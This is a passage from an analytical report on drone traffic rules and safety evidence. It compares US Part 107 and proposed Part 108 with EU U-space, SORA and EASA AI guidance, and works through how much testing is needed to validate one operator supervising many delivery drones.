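Under Part 107, the operator must keep a drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put the number of waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight at more than 1,000 as of December 2025. Each applicant must explain how its drones will detect and avoid other aircraft. A June 2025 executive order directed the FAA to start using AI tools to help review waiver applications.

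Companies that deliver parcels for payment also need an air carrier certificate under Part 135, which covers charter airlines, as well as exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft. Seven drone operators have such a certificate, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

Part 107 makes one person, the remote pilot in command, directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it. That person must pass a written test on subjects such as airspace, weather and emergencies, but not a flying test. DroneLife pointed out that waivers had to be in one person's name even when that person worked for a company. The law can therefore hold someone responsible even if they had no part in choosing the sensors, maps or software.

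The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, wants to replace this system. Its *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* calls it a patchwork that has limited growth and slowed innovation. But the system lets the FAA set conditions to suit each company, such as the two-mile watch around each of Wing's drones. A general rule has to specify such conditions in advance or leave them to the company.

### A supervisor and a coordinator instead of a pilot

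Part 108 would make the company responsible. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), the company would have to name an operations supervisor, who answers for overall safety, compliance with the rules and adequate staff training. It would also appoint flight coordinators, who watch particular flights and intervene when necessary. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments* says companies would appoint coordinators "as needed", so some highly automated services might have none.

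Neither role requires a pilot certificate. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) explains that both would involve a government background check. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says companies would keep records of staff training and of who was assigned to each flight. Such records could have shown who was watching the two drones at Tolleson.

The FAA reasons that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease", as quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules* (2025). It adds that companies rely on technology partly because nobody on board can take control. This describes parcel delivery well, but it is a weak reason to drop the FAA's test, because Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most operator training.

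The FAA's oversight of that training would depend on the kind of approval. Permits would cover lower-risk flights with less oversight, and a delivery company could use one to fly up to 100 active drones weighing no more than 55 pounds each. Larger or riskier services would need a certificate. The FAA would then review the planned operation and require a training programme and a safety management system, according to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*. A safety management system is a company's routine for finding hazards, correcting them and checking that the correction worked.

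A company with 20 drones could operate under a permit, so its coordinators might never go through a training programme that the FAA had reviewed. This makes sense if risk depends mainly on fleet size, but the difficulty of a coordinator's job depends on how many drones that person supervises. A coordinator who supervises all 20 drones at one company may have a harder job than one at a company where 20 coordinators share 200 drones.

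Part 108 would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds but would not let them carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Companies that want to fly passengers without a pilot on board would have to seek approval another way. The FAA covered pilot training for piloted air taxis in a separate 2024 rule.

### Commands instead of a control stick

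Under the proposal, a flight coordinator would give the drone high-level commands, such as "return to base", without steering it directly. The software would determine how to execute them. In comments summarised by DLA Piper (2025), industry groups and many operators objected that this would almost entirely rule out manual control. They argued that it would remove human intervention as a final safeguard and halt services that depend on skilled pilots.

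The FAA's argument is stronger for a delivery fleet. A coordinator who steers one drone by hand neglects the other 19, and delay on the radio link makes precise steering difficult. The controllers in Janisch's study also struggled most when they directed drones one at a time.

The objection is stronger for a pilot who flies a single drone around a damaged bridge. That pilot has no other aircraft to neglect and may need to look behind a particular girder, which is hard to express as a high-level command. The FAA could account for this by tying the limit on manual control to the number of drones per person.

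The proposal contains no formula for that number. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reported that the FAA would evaluate proposals to fly several drones at once on a case-by-case basis. On this point, Part 108 would work much like the waivers it is meant to replace. Case-by-case evaluation is reasonable while there is so little evidence, but it will produce consistent decisions only if the FAA asks every company for similar evidence.

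### What the data services must provide

Delivery companies would also have to use automated data service providers. These firms correspond to the UAS service suppliers in the Dallas trials, and a companion rule, Part 146, would require the FAA to certify them. They would mainly handle strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring, which means checking that each drone stays inside the airspace reserved for it. Providers would have to keep test data and a record of software revisions. Investigators could use that record after crashes like the two in Pendleton that followed a software update.

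According to GAO, the FAA wrote in its proposal that the trials in North Texas showed that industry "can effectively self govern many aspects" of a traffic system. The trials support this conclusion for light traffic and for companies that volunteered to follow a common standard, but they are weaker evidence about a crowded city.

### Aircraft that send no signal

Conformance monitoring keeps drones away from each other's reserved airspace, but a crop duster does not reserve any. Today, small drones must give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this for some encounters. A drone would still have to yield in four cases, listed in Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*:

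- the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B or an approved electronic device;
- the encounter takes place in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports;
- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- the drone is over an area in the highest of five population categories.

Anywhere else, a crewed aircraft that sends no signal would have to give way to the drone.

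Many aircraft have no transmitter, including gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters. Police and military aircraft may also switch theirs off on certain missions. The National Agricultural Aviation Association says in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". AOPA, the association for private pilots, says in *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* that it coordinated its objections with firefighting, agricultural and balloon pilots. It wants to keep the existing principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft generally gives way, and to require drones to detect every aircraft, with or without a transmitter.

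A simple calculation supports the pilots. If a crop duster flying at 140 mph meets a drone flying at 60 mph head-on, they approach each other at about 90 metres per second. Long-standing FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to notice an aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and turn, so the crop duster's pilot would have to spot the drone about 1,125 metres away. At that distance, a drone one metre wide looks as small as a 2 cm coin 22 metres away. A drone on a collision course also appears almost motionless to the pilot, which makes it even harder to notice.

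Hang-glider pilots raised a similar objection in a 2022 letter cited by GAO. Their association told the FAA that they could not give way to drones that are hard to see and are faster and more manoeuvrable than hang gliders.

### The drone companies' case

Drone companies told GAO that ADS-B is the most effective technology available for avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position. One said its drones could detect such aircraft a few miles away. At three miles, the crop duster in the example would be about 54 seconds from the drone, which would give software, and perhaps a person, enough time to respond.

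The alternatives all have drawbacks. Cameras can mistake birds for aircraft and can miss aircraft hidden by clouds. Microphones pick up wind and traffic noise. Ground radar works at night, but it can have a short range and is hard to move. Extra sensors also add weight, so a drone does more damage if it hits an aircraft. Most of the waivers GAO examined rely on ADS-B, although the FAA has approved at least one operator for each of the other technologies.

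These are good reasons to want more crewed aircraft to broadcast, but they do not explain how a pilot could give way to an unseen drone. If the drone has only an ADS-B receiver, its operator does not know about an aircraft that isn't broadcasting either. The proposal gives the drone priority in these encounters, even though the pilot and the drone's operator may both be unaware of the other aircraft.

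The FAA's answer is a cheap portable transmitter that any pilot could carry to keep the right of way. When the agency tested prototypes in 2024, the signal weakened depending on where the device was in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and these effects could multiply. The devices also still needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission. An earlier FAA standard for a simplified transmitter had not led to any product that pilots could buy, partly because of development costs. Some pilots also object to broadcasting because they fear the authorities will use the signal to enforce noise rules.

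Crewed aircraft cannot easily detect drones electronically either. The FAA generally bars small drones from broadcasting by ADS-B, because large numbers of them could overload the frequencies. Drones do send a separate identification signal over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but its range varies greatly and the FAA did not design it for pilots.

GAO looked at the FAA's plans for a system in which drones and other aircraft exchange positions. The FAA expects the first parts to operate around 2035. Its roadmap for drones' detect-and-avoid technology runs to 2030, but GAO found no milestones after 2026 and recommended that the FAA set out who will do what and by when. The Department of Transportation agreed.

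GAO also reports that since 2006 the NTSB had investigated 37 drone incidents in the United States, of which five were collisions with crewed aircraft. Most of those years had few flights beyond visual line of sight, so these low numbers are a poor guide to the risk when drones make thousands of deliveries a day.

In January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days to hear more about this dispute. According to Adams and Reese's *Part 108 Update*, the notice says many commenters opposed the new right-of-way rules, while requiring transmitters at low altitude had significant support. A smaller group thought drone companies should bear more of the cost.

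### Europe's answer is to make pilots visible

European law requires crewed aircraft to be electronically visible in certain designated areas. Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, lets national governments designate these areas, called U-space airspace. Under a companion regulation, pilots of crewed aircraft who enter them without air traffic control must make themselves visible through ADS-B, a low-power radio device or the mobile phone network. Where controllers provide a service, they keep crewed aircraft and drones apart by dynamic airspace reconfiguration, the task Janisch's participants performed.

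The European rule is a better compromise than the American proposal because it doesn't require pilots to avoid something they can't see. A glider pilot who stays outside U-space needs no new equipment. But a transmitter can fail, and the rule helps only in areas that a government has designated.

Inside U-space, a drone company has to use at least four services from a certified provider:

| Service | What it does |
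|---|---|
| Network identification | Shares each drone's identity and position during the flight |
| Geo-awareness | Supplies current airspace limits and geofences |
| Flight authorisation | Checks each planned flight for conflicts before take-off |
| Traffic information | Warns of other aircraft near the drone |

European governments can also require weather information and conformance monitoring. The American proposal treats conformance monitoring as a basic service. Europe's choice to make it optional is hard to understand, because reservations offer little protection from a drone that strays.

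The regulation also settles which flights get priority, a question that NASA's test crews and the Swedish controllers had left open. Police, medical and rescue flights come first, and otherwise priority goes to whichever plan was filed first. A company therefore cannot "always decline" to move for others, but it can gain an advantage by filing early, perhaps for flights it is not sure it will make.

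When a traffic warning arrives, the drone operator must act to avoid a collision. The regulation does not specify whether a person or the software should do so.

### A risk score for the flight

European drone rules divide flights into three categories by risk. Flying parcels beyond visual line of sight over a suburb normally falls into the middle category, called "specific", which requires authorisation from the national aviation authority. Companies usually apply using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). An international group of aviation authorities published version 2.5 in 2024, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it the following year.

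Suppose a company wants to fly a drone 1.5 metres wide, at up to 30 metres per second, over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. The assessment runs roughly as follows:

1. The drone's size and speed and the density of people below give an initial ground risk class of 6.
2. The company can lower the class with evidence. If most people are indoors and a parachute softens the impact, for instance, the class may fall to 4.
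3. The airspace gives an air risk class from a (lowest) to d. Low flight over a town in uncontrolled airspace starts at class c.
4. The two results together give a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the company must supply. Ground class 4 and air class c give level IV.
5. The company then has to meet a list of safety objectives, with stricter evidence at higher levels.

The air risk class also determines how well the drone must detect other aircraft. The company should be able to detect about 90 per cent of nearby aircraft in class c and about 50 per cent in class b. Suppose 80 per cent of local aircraft broadcast their positions. A perfect receiver would then be good enough for class b but not for class c. In class c, the company would have to add a sensor, show that the airspace was quieter than its class suggests, or fly where pilots have to broadcast their positions.

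This approach quantifies something that the American proposal handles through right-of-way rules. The number is only as accurate as the company's estimate of local traffic, and aircraft that don't broadcast their position are the hardest to count.

Several of SORA's objectives concern people. The crew must be trained, fit for duty and able to coordinate with each other. The displays must not confuse the crew, cause unreasonable fatigue or contribute to mistakes. At levels II and III, the company can support its claim that the displays meet this requirement by inspecting or analysing them. At level IV, it must use demonstrations or simulations, and it must justify why any simulation is realistic enough.

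The steps that produce the risk level do not consider the number of drones per pilot. A pilot with one drone and a pilot with 20 identical ones over the same suburb both start at level IV. The difference has to be shown in the evidence about training and displays, where the result depends on how demanding a test the company designs and the authority accepts.

### EASA's levels of AI

SORA applies to a drone service whether its software follows fixed rules or has learned from data. EASA has separate guidance for machine learning, with three levels that each have two parts. Applied to a delivery fleet, they might look like this:

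| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: assistance | The system helps the person take in information | It highlights the drone with the weakest battery |
| 1B: assistance | The system supports the person's decision | It recommends recalling two drones |
| 2A: human-AI teaming, cooperation | The system does its assigned part under the person's direction | It reroutes drones around a new geofence and reports each change |
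| 2B: human-AI teaming, collaboration | Both work towards a shared goal and can divide the tasks differently as they go | In a storm, it agrees with the operator to take over the healthy drones |
| 3A: advanced automation | The system decides and acts, and the person can override it | It runs every flight, and the operator can stop any of them |
| 3B: advanced automation | The system decides and acts, and the person cannot override it | It lands a drone after losing contact with the operator |

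EASA's 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. Its human factors objectives become more demanding as the system does more of the work. At Level 2A, the system should help people understand the situation. At Level 2B, it should also support a shared understanding, so that people can tell what information the system has and the system can track what they know. If something abnormal happens, the system should identify the problem, explain the likely cause, propose a response and describe the expected consequences. It should also detect when a person makes a poor decision under time pressure, and warn them.

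Wing's pilots needed that kind of warning about the wind, and a simple alarm without machine learning could have given it. This suggests that at least some of EASA's objectives for human-AI teaming would also be useful for conventional automation, which the guidance does not cover.

The levels are harder to assign than the table suggests, because the same software may fall under different levels depending on how many drones it handles. A learned system that reroutes a single drone while its operator follows every change looks like Level 2A. If the system handles 20 drones, the operator can no longer follow every change and mostly steps in when something goes wrong, which is closer to Level 3A. A company could therefore design its system under the Level 2 guidance and then operate it in a way that the guidance does not cover.

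EASA has begun to turn the guidance into formal specifications. It published its first proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. This proposal also stops at Level 2. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular branches of aviation. The specifications are not binding until EASA adopts them, but companies can use the draft to see what evidence the agency is likely to want.

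### One person with 20 delivery drones

Suppose a company wants one person to supervise 20 delivery drones over a suburb. The three sets of rules would treat that person quite differently:

| | United States today | Proposed Part 108 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The remote pilot in command, along with the company that holds the certificate | The company, through its operations supervisor | The company and the remote pilot it names for each flight |
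| What must the person have? | An FAA certificate based on a written test, and company training | A background check and company training | Training suited to the level of risk |
| What must the company show about the work? | Whatever the FAA asks for in the waiver or exemption | Whatever the FAA asks for in its case-by-case evaluation | That the displays suit the crew, by demonstration or simulation at level IV |
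| Is there a limit of 20 or any other number? | Only in each approval | Only in each approval | Only in each approval |
| What if a crewed aircraft sends no signal? | The drone gives way | The drone gives way only in some places | The remote pilot must avoid it, and in U-space it has to be visible |

Suppose a light aircraft crosses the suburb and will pass close to five of the drones at about the same time. It broadcasts its position, so the person gets 54 seconds of warning, as in the earlier example. If checking each drone and sending a command takes 12 seconds, the fifth command goes out after 60 seconds, six seconds too late.

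Under current American rules, the remote pilot has final authority over all five flights, even though nobody could have made five separate decisions in time. European law has a similar weakness. It requires the remote pilot to avoid any risk of collision with a crewed aircraft and to break off a flight that becomes dangerous. If an operation has no pilot who can intervene, the company must assign those tasks in some other way, but a person overseeing 20 drones with a "return to base" button still counts as a pilot who can intervene.

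Part 108 assigns responsibility more sensibly, to the company. The company chose the ratio, the software and the staffing, so it should answer for a workload that no individual could have managed. But this can leave nobody in the control room with a clear duty to act. Before the flight, the company has to settle whether a flight coordinator who sees an aircraft coming should recall the drones or let them avoid it by themselves.

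European rules require better evidence than American ones that the person in control can do the job. At level IV, the company must test people on the displays, or on a realistic simulation of them, before the authority approves the service. Part 108 would require training records, but its text gives the FAA no comparable standard for judging whether the trained person can cope. The FAA could add such a standard to its case-by-case evaluations without changing the rule.

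Neither the American nor the European rules specify how many drones should need help at once during a test, how long the person should have been watching an uneventful screen beforehand, or how often the automation should give wrong advice. A European company could therefore run its demonstration on a calm afternoon with one fault at a time, and an American company could offer the FAA the same results. An authority that approves 20 drones per person has to set these conditions itself.

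## How much testing is enough to trust the human and the automation together

An authority that sets the conditions for a test also has to decide how many successful runs are enough. Suppose a company wants one operator to supervise 20 delivery drones over a city and promises no more than one collision with a crewed aircraft per million flight hours. Its safety argument has three steps, here with invented figures:

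1. A crewed aircraft comes onto a collision course with a drone no more than once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. The drone's automatic avoidance fails in no more than one in 100 of these encounters.
3. The operator notices the failure and prevents the collision at least nine times out of ten.

Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/100 and 1/10 gives one collision per million hours. Without the operator, the rate would be one per 100,000 hours. The company can try to prove the final figure by flying, or look for evidence for each step.

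### Three million hours without an accident

If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system passes a series of tests without a failure, statisticians can use the rule of three to estimate how high its true failure rate could still be. They divide 3 by the number of tests, which gives an upper limit at about 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 simulator runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10 per cent per run. To support a claim of one accident per million flight hours, a company needs about three million hours without an accident.

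If each of Amazon's nearly 6,000 daily flights lasted ten minutes, they would total about 1,000 hours a day and take more than eight years to reach three million hours. One accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Testing the steps separately takes much less data. By the same rule, 3,000 hours of traffic observation without a collision course would support the first step, 300 encounters without a failed avoidance the second, and 30 clean runs with real operators the third. If some trials end in failure, the company needs a larger sample, but still far less than three million hours.

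However, the company can multiply the three figures only if the operator succeeds nine times out of ten in the encounters that the software gets wrong. If the drone's camera misses a helicopter, the operator's screen may not show it either. The operator's success rate would then be close to zero, even after a perfect score in a simulator that displayed every helicopter. The collision rate would return to one per 100,000 hours. The 30 runs therefore have to begin with realistic automation failures, and the display must show only what a real operator would see.

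Such runs measure how often people fail once a problem has arisen. The planned conflicts that led to losses of separation in Janisch's experiments did the same. The company still has to use traffic data to find out how often the problem arises.

### Thirty runs by five people

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and repeated runs by the same person are not independent. Suppose one operator in ten would always overlook a certain alarm. A group of 30 operators has a 4 per cent chance of including no such person, so a test in which nobody misses the alarm is good evidence against a problem this common. A group of five has a 59 per cent chance of including none, however many runs each person completes.

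A common correction reduces the number of runs to an effective number:

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of runs per person, and r is the correlation between runs by the same person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). If five people complete six runs each and r is 0.5, the 30 runs provide less information than nine independent runs would. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 10 per cent to roughly 30 per cent.

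People also learn, as Wing's pilots did between their two sessions, so a later run tests someone who knows what kind of surprise to expect. Recruiting thirty operators for one run each costs more than recruiting five for six runs each, but it provides much better evidence about how operators respond to surprises.

Flight hours can be repetitive too. A million hours in the Arizona sun are weak evidence about sleet in Chicago.

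### Ten thousand encounters with an Amazon drone

Nobody can test the second step by sending hundreds of drones at real helicopters. Engineers instead use fast-time simulation, in which a computer runs the encounters without human participants and much faster than real time. Studies of collision avoidance for airliners can include millions of encounters. The computer runs each encounter with and without the avoidance system, and the engineers calculate the risk ratio:

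risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it

A ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every collision, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference overall. Regulators accept this measure internationally, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). Many studies count near mid-air collisions instead of actual collisions. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Simulations can then treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape.

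In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Amazon engineers Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 encounters between crewed aircraft and Amazon's MK30, the drone model that hit the crane in Tolleson. They used a statistical model of the detector instead of simulated camera images, and it missed aircraft and misjudged their positions as often as the real detector does. When the software predicted a collision, the drone moved up to 30 metres off its path, flew parallel to the path and later returned to it. The closest approach came less than 20 seconds after the drone first detected the aircraft, and no human took part.

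The engineers compared two rules for choosing which way the drone should move. Under the first, it moved directly away from the point where the software expected the other aircraft to pass. Under the second, it moved at right angles to the plane containing both aircraft's directions of flight, because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly, and most of the resulting error lies in that plane.

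| Other aircraft | Collisions without avoidance | Moving away from the predicted point | Moving away from the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloons | 566 | 1 | 1 |
| Helicopters | 234 | 38 | 16 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 22 | 12 |
| Ultralights | 62 | 20 | 5 |
| All | 980 | 81 | 34 |
| Risk ratio | | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The second rule was clearly better, and the 95 per cent upper limit on its risk ratio was 4.6 per cent. In nine of the 34 remaining collisions, the drone would have been safe if it had stayed on its path.

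The overall figure depends heavily on balloons, which accounted for 13 per cent of the encounters but 58 per cent of the collisions without avoidance. Excluding balloons, 33 of 414 collisions remain when avoidance is used, a risk ratio of 8 per cent. Callari and colleagues did not weight the aircraft types by how often a drone would meet them, and they recommend using the separate ratios for airspace with a different mix. For helicopters, the ratio was 6.8 per cent, with an upper limit of 10.4. The company in the example allowed for 1 per cent, so if it used this system in a city where most encounters were with helicopters, its collision rate would be about seven times its target.

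These results are not directly comparable with the target for small drones set by the standards body ASTM. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives that target as a risk ratio of 0.18, or 18 per cent, against aircraft that cooperate by sharing their position. That study counted near mid-air collisions, whereas Callari and colleagues counted a collision only when an aircraft came within about 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically, or 17.5 metres for a balloon. A system could therefore be good at preventing impacts and still leave many near misses.

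### A model of the person who responds

When the safety argument relies on a person, the simulation needs a model of that person. The simplest model assumes that the person always obeys an alert after a fixed delay. The international standard for airline pilots assumes a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and two and a half seconds for later ones.

Real people vary much more. *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used a model built from experiments with remote pilots. On average, the modelled pilots took five seconds to start responding, 11 seconds to coordinate with air traffic control and three seconds to carry out the manoeuvre. They sometimes turned less than the software advised, as the real pilots had.

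Without a call to a controller, the delay in this model averages eight seconds. Equipment adds about five more seconds for sensing, processing, display and the radio link in both directions.

Suppose a person had a full 20 seconds of warning to respond in Amazon's encounters. If the equipment uses five seconds and the drone needs another five to get clear, the operator has ten. The two human delays in the model total eight seconds on average, but they follow exponential distributions, in which most values are short and a few are very long. Their total exceeds ten seconds in 28 per cent of cases, nearly three times the failure rate that the company assumed for its operator.

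The model describes pilots of larger aircraft, and someone with 20 drones would probably take longer, so the company should not rely on its operator to prevent a collision in the last 20 seconds. The operator would be more useful earlier, for example by recalling drones when a helicopter broadcasts its position from several miles away. The company would then have to rewrite the third step, because an early recall is a separate safeguard and does not correct a failed manoeuvre.

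### What ten more seconds cost

In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) measured the effect of a slower response in 72 simulated encounters between two remotely piloted aircraft flying at 120 to 140 knots. Both aircraft had ACAS Xu, a system that shows the pilot which turns and climb rates to avoid and gives direct instructions if a collision becomes likely.

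The researchers counted how often the aircraft failed to remain "well clear", a buffer of about 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically that also allows for closing speed. The total delay for most responses was either 4.5 seconds or, with a call to air traffic control, 14.5 seconds. When the pilots followed only the early guidance and the sensors were perfect, the results were:

| How the pilots manoeuvred | Failures with a 4.5-second delay | Failures with a 14.5-second delay |
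|---|---|---|
| Horizontally and vertically | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Only vertically | 12.5% | 23.6% |
| Only horizontally | 16.7% | 27.8% |

The first row is a change from two encounters to seven, so the exact ratio means little. The researchers then ran each encounter ten times with sensor errors, and failures in that row rose from 0.8 to 4.2 per cent. Both comparisons show that a company could make the same system look several times safer by assuming a faster pilot.

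A quick response had a drawback too. In one encounter with the short delay, the two aircraft were still dodging each other when the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have passed. Stroeve and colleagues doubt that real pilots would continue like this. A model with only a delay and a rule for obeying instructions can therefore underestimate people as well as overestimate them.

It can also overestimate how reliably they follow instructions. In an earlier experiment that Stroeve and colleagues cite, remote pilots followed 94 per cent of initial instructions to turn, but less than half from the fourth update onwards. They took 2.8 seconds to respond on average, but some took more than ten. In a separate paper, Stroeve writes that validation studies have considered variation in pilot performance and sensor errors only to a limited extent.

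A study for the FAA gives a rough idea of how much late detection increases risk for small drones. In *Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid*, Bagnall, Kriz and colleagues simulated pairs of drones that detected each other by their identification signals and avoided each other automatically. With the smallest of three safety buffers, the risk ratio rose from 0.005 when detection began at 300 metres to 0.044 at 200 metres and 0.354 at 100 metres.

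If two drones approach each other at 20 metres per second, they get 100 metres closer in five seconds. Waiting five seconds after detection at 300 metres would therefore increase the risk about ninefold, and waiting ten seconds about seventyfold. These figures are approximate because the software could use the wait to improve its estimate of the other drone's path, but they still show how little time there is to ask a person for permission.

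### Seven conditions to vary

A company could choose its avoidance system and response times well but test them only under easy conditions. A test of the human and the automation together has to vary at least seven conditions, and no single method suits all of them.

| Condition | Method to start with | What that method misses |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Fast-time simulation | How people cope with a crowded screen |
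| Aircraft per operator | Simulator with real operators | Failures too rare to appear in a few dozen runs |
| Link delay and loss | Flight trial | Places, weather and radio interference outside the trial |
| Simultaneous failures | Simulator with real operators | Combinations that the designers did not think of |
| Long quiet periods | Monitoring of real shifts | How operators respond to emergencies that hardly ever happen |
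| Operator experience | Simulator with novices and experienced operators | Habits that develop over months |
| Software updates | Fast-time simulation of the old and new versions | Whether operators understand the new behaviour |

Fast-time simulation can cover thousands of traffic patterns, but its results depend on the researchers' assumptions. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) describes a simulation of air taxi traffic that used a fixed risk ratio of 0.005 to account for collision avoidance manoeuvres instead of simulating them. If the true ratio in dense traffic were 0.05, the estimate of collisions would be ten times too low.

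Engineers need flight tests as well as simulations, because simulations can miss problems with radio links. Serres and colleagues concluded from simulation that link interruptions of up to three seconds were acceptable for detect-and-avoid. Bagnall and colleagues assumed in their simulation that a drone received every signal within a set distance, but their flight tests showed that a drone's own transmitter could interfere with its receiver and shorten that distance. Updates could also arrive five or more seconds apart, while one of the avoidance programs they used could continue for only two or three seconds without one. They did not know enough about radio interference in cities to say whether the system would work there.

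A flight trial can measure people as well as equipment. For ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation*, researchers flew a series of tests to find out how well pilots see other aircraft. Such data can improve the human model in a simulation. However, safety rules keep the aircraft in a trial well apart, and the pilots know they are in a test.

Quiet periods are the hardest condition to reproduce, because an operator who agrees to a one-hour experiment expects something to happen in that hour. The company could insert one simulated fault into each real eight-hour shift without announcing the time. Thirty operators would provide 30 independent responses in a day. But a simulated fault could distract an operator from a real one, so a colleague would have to watch the real drones, which would change the conditions slightly.

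Operators' experience can improve or worsen test results. Novices may not recognise a fault, while experienced operators may have learned to ignore an alarm that is usually false. *UAS in the Airspace* (Neto, Baum and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on drones in shared airspace, repeatedly notes that studies ignored how familiar controllers were with drones. It argues that unfamiliarity increases workload now and that the effect may shrink as drones become common. A test with today's controllers may therefore exaggerate some problems and miss the complacency that could replace them.

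### Finding the worst combinations

The seven conditions also interact. A two-second link delay may be harmless with five drones but dangerous with 20 if several fail at once. Even with two settings for each condition, there are 128 combinations. Thirty clean runs of each would total 3,840, too many for most companies to carry out with real operators.

A cheaper approach is to have a computer search for the worst combinations and then test people on those. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search that uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways a simulated system could fail. The researchers tried it on aircraft with identical collision avoidance systems. The simulated pilots always responded to the first instruction after five seconds and to later ones after three, so the search could not find failures caused by a slow or unresponsive pilot. For a drone service, the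 search should be able to vary the human's response time as well as the traffic.

Formal proof can establish more than a search can, but, as with the air taxi copilot, it may assume the response the company needs to test.

The combinations that cause the most trouble in the computer model should then be tested in the simulator, with operators who have not seen them before. The company should also include some ordinary runs, because if every run contains a disaster, operators will expect one, and nobody will learn how often they intervene when the automation is working correctly.

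### The m:N validation subgroup

ASTM's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) covers how to test the avoidance system and what data to collect. There is no comparable guide for testing the whole team of people and drones.

The m:N Working Group has a new validation and verification subgroup that aims to develop an evaluation framework for safe m:N operations, according to Aptima's summary. Wendy Ljungren of the company Anzen Unmanned leads the subgroup. Five participants outlined its work at the group's July 2025 meeting, defining validation as having the right requirements and verification as meeting them. For example, a company could verify that its operators answer every alarm within ten seconds, but the requirement would be invalid if they had only five seconds to respond.

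The measurements in the outline include workload, task performance, and how often drones leave their reserved airspace, come too close to other aircraft, cross a geofence or crash. The participants also considered measuring the load on equipment, such as radio bandwidth and ground radar. This is a sensible addition, because a saturated radar could deprive every operator of information at once.

For the same reason, the outline includes an analysis of common causes, meaning single faults that affect many drones or several safeguards at once. This addresses the main weakness in the company's three-step argument. The outline also covers how a company would know that its simulator is good enough. The suggested check is whether simulated and live flights match. This works well for the drones' movements but less well for people, who may behave differently when no real aircraft is at risk.

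It is also unclear whether a company should prove a whole envelope of crew and fleet sizes, or start with one drone per person and add more step by step. Small steps limit the harm if something goes wrong, but a good result at one step does not guarantee a good result at the next, because waiting times rise much faster than fleet size, as the queueing calculation showed. A larger crew is not always safer either. At the same meeting, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said that going from one operator to two had caused confusion in some operations where the roles were less clearly defined. It is probably best to explore the whole envelope in simulation, then move towards its edge in small steps with real drones.

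A second subgroup, on interventions and exceptions, is developing simulations of how problems accumulate and compete for an operator's attention. Companies could run each scenario thousands of times before applying for FAA approval, according to Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* The validation subgroup may use these results or merge its project with this one. Its outline does not yet specify how many operators a company should test or what failure rate is acceptable, so two companies could follow the same framework and provide very different amounts of evidence.

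### Testing again after an update

Even a thorough test applies only to the software version tested. Suppose a fleet flies 1,000 hours a day and receives an update every month. Each version then flies about 30,000 hours. If those hours include no accidents, they support a claim of no more than one accident per 10,000 hours. To count hours from earlier versions, the company has to show that the updates did not affect the relevant risk.

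Callari and colleagues compared two avoidance rules on the same encounters, which is a good model for testing an update. Switching from the first rule to the second would prevent 56 collisions and cause nine new ones, reducing the total from 81 to 34. The change is worthwhile, but the nine new collisions are worth investigating because they may have a common cause that engineers can fix, and because operators who know the old version will not expect them.

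A change outside the avoidance software can matter just as much. When the engineers halved the vertical room for a manoeuvre to 15 metres, the second rule lost much of its effect because it usually sends the drone up or down. Its risk ratio was then 12.7 per cent, against 8.8 per cent for the first rule, which had previously been the worse of the two. A new height limit on a route could therefore reverse which rule is better.

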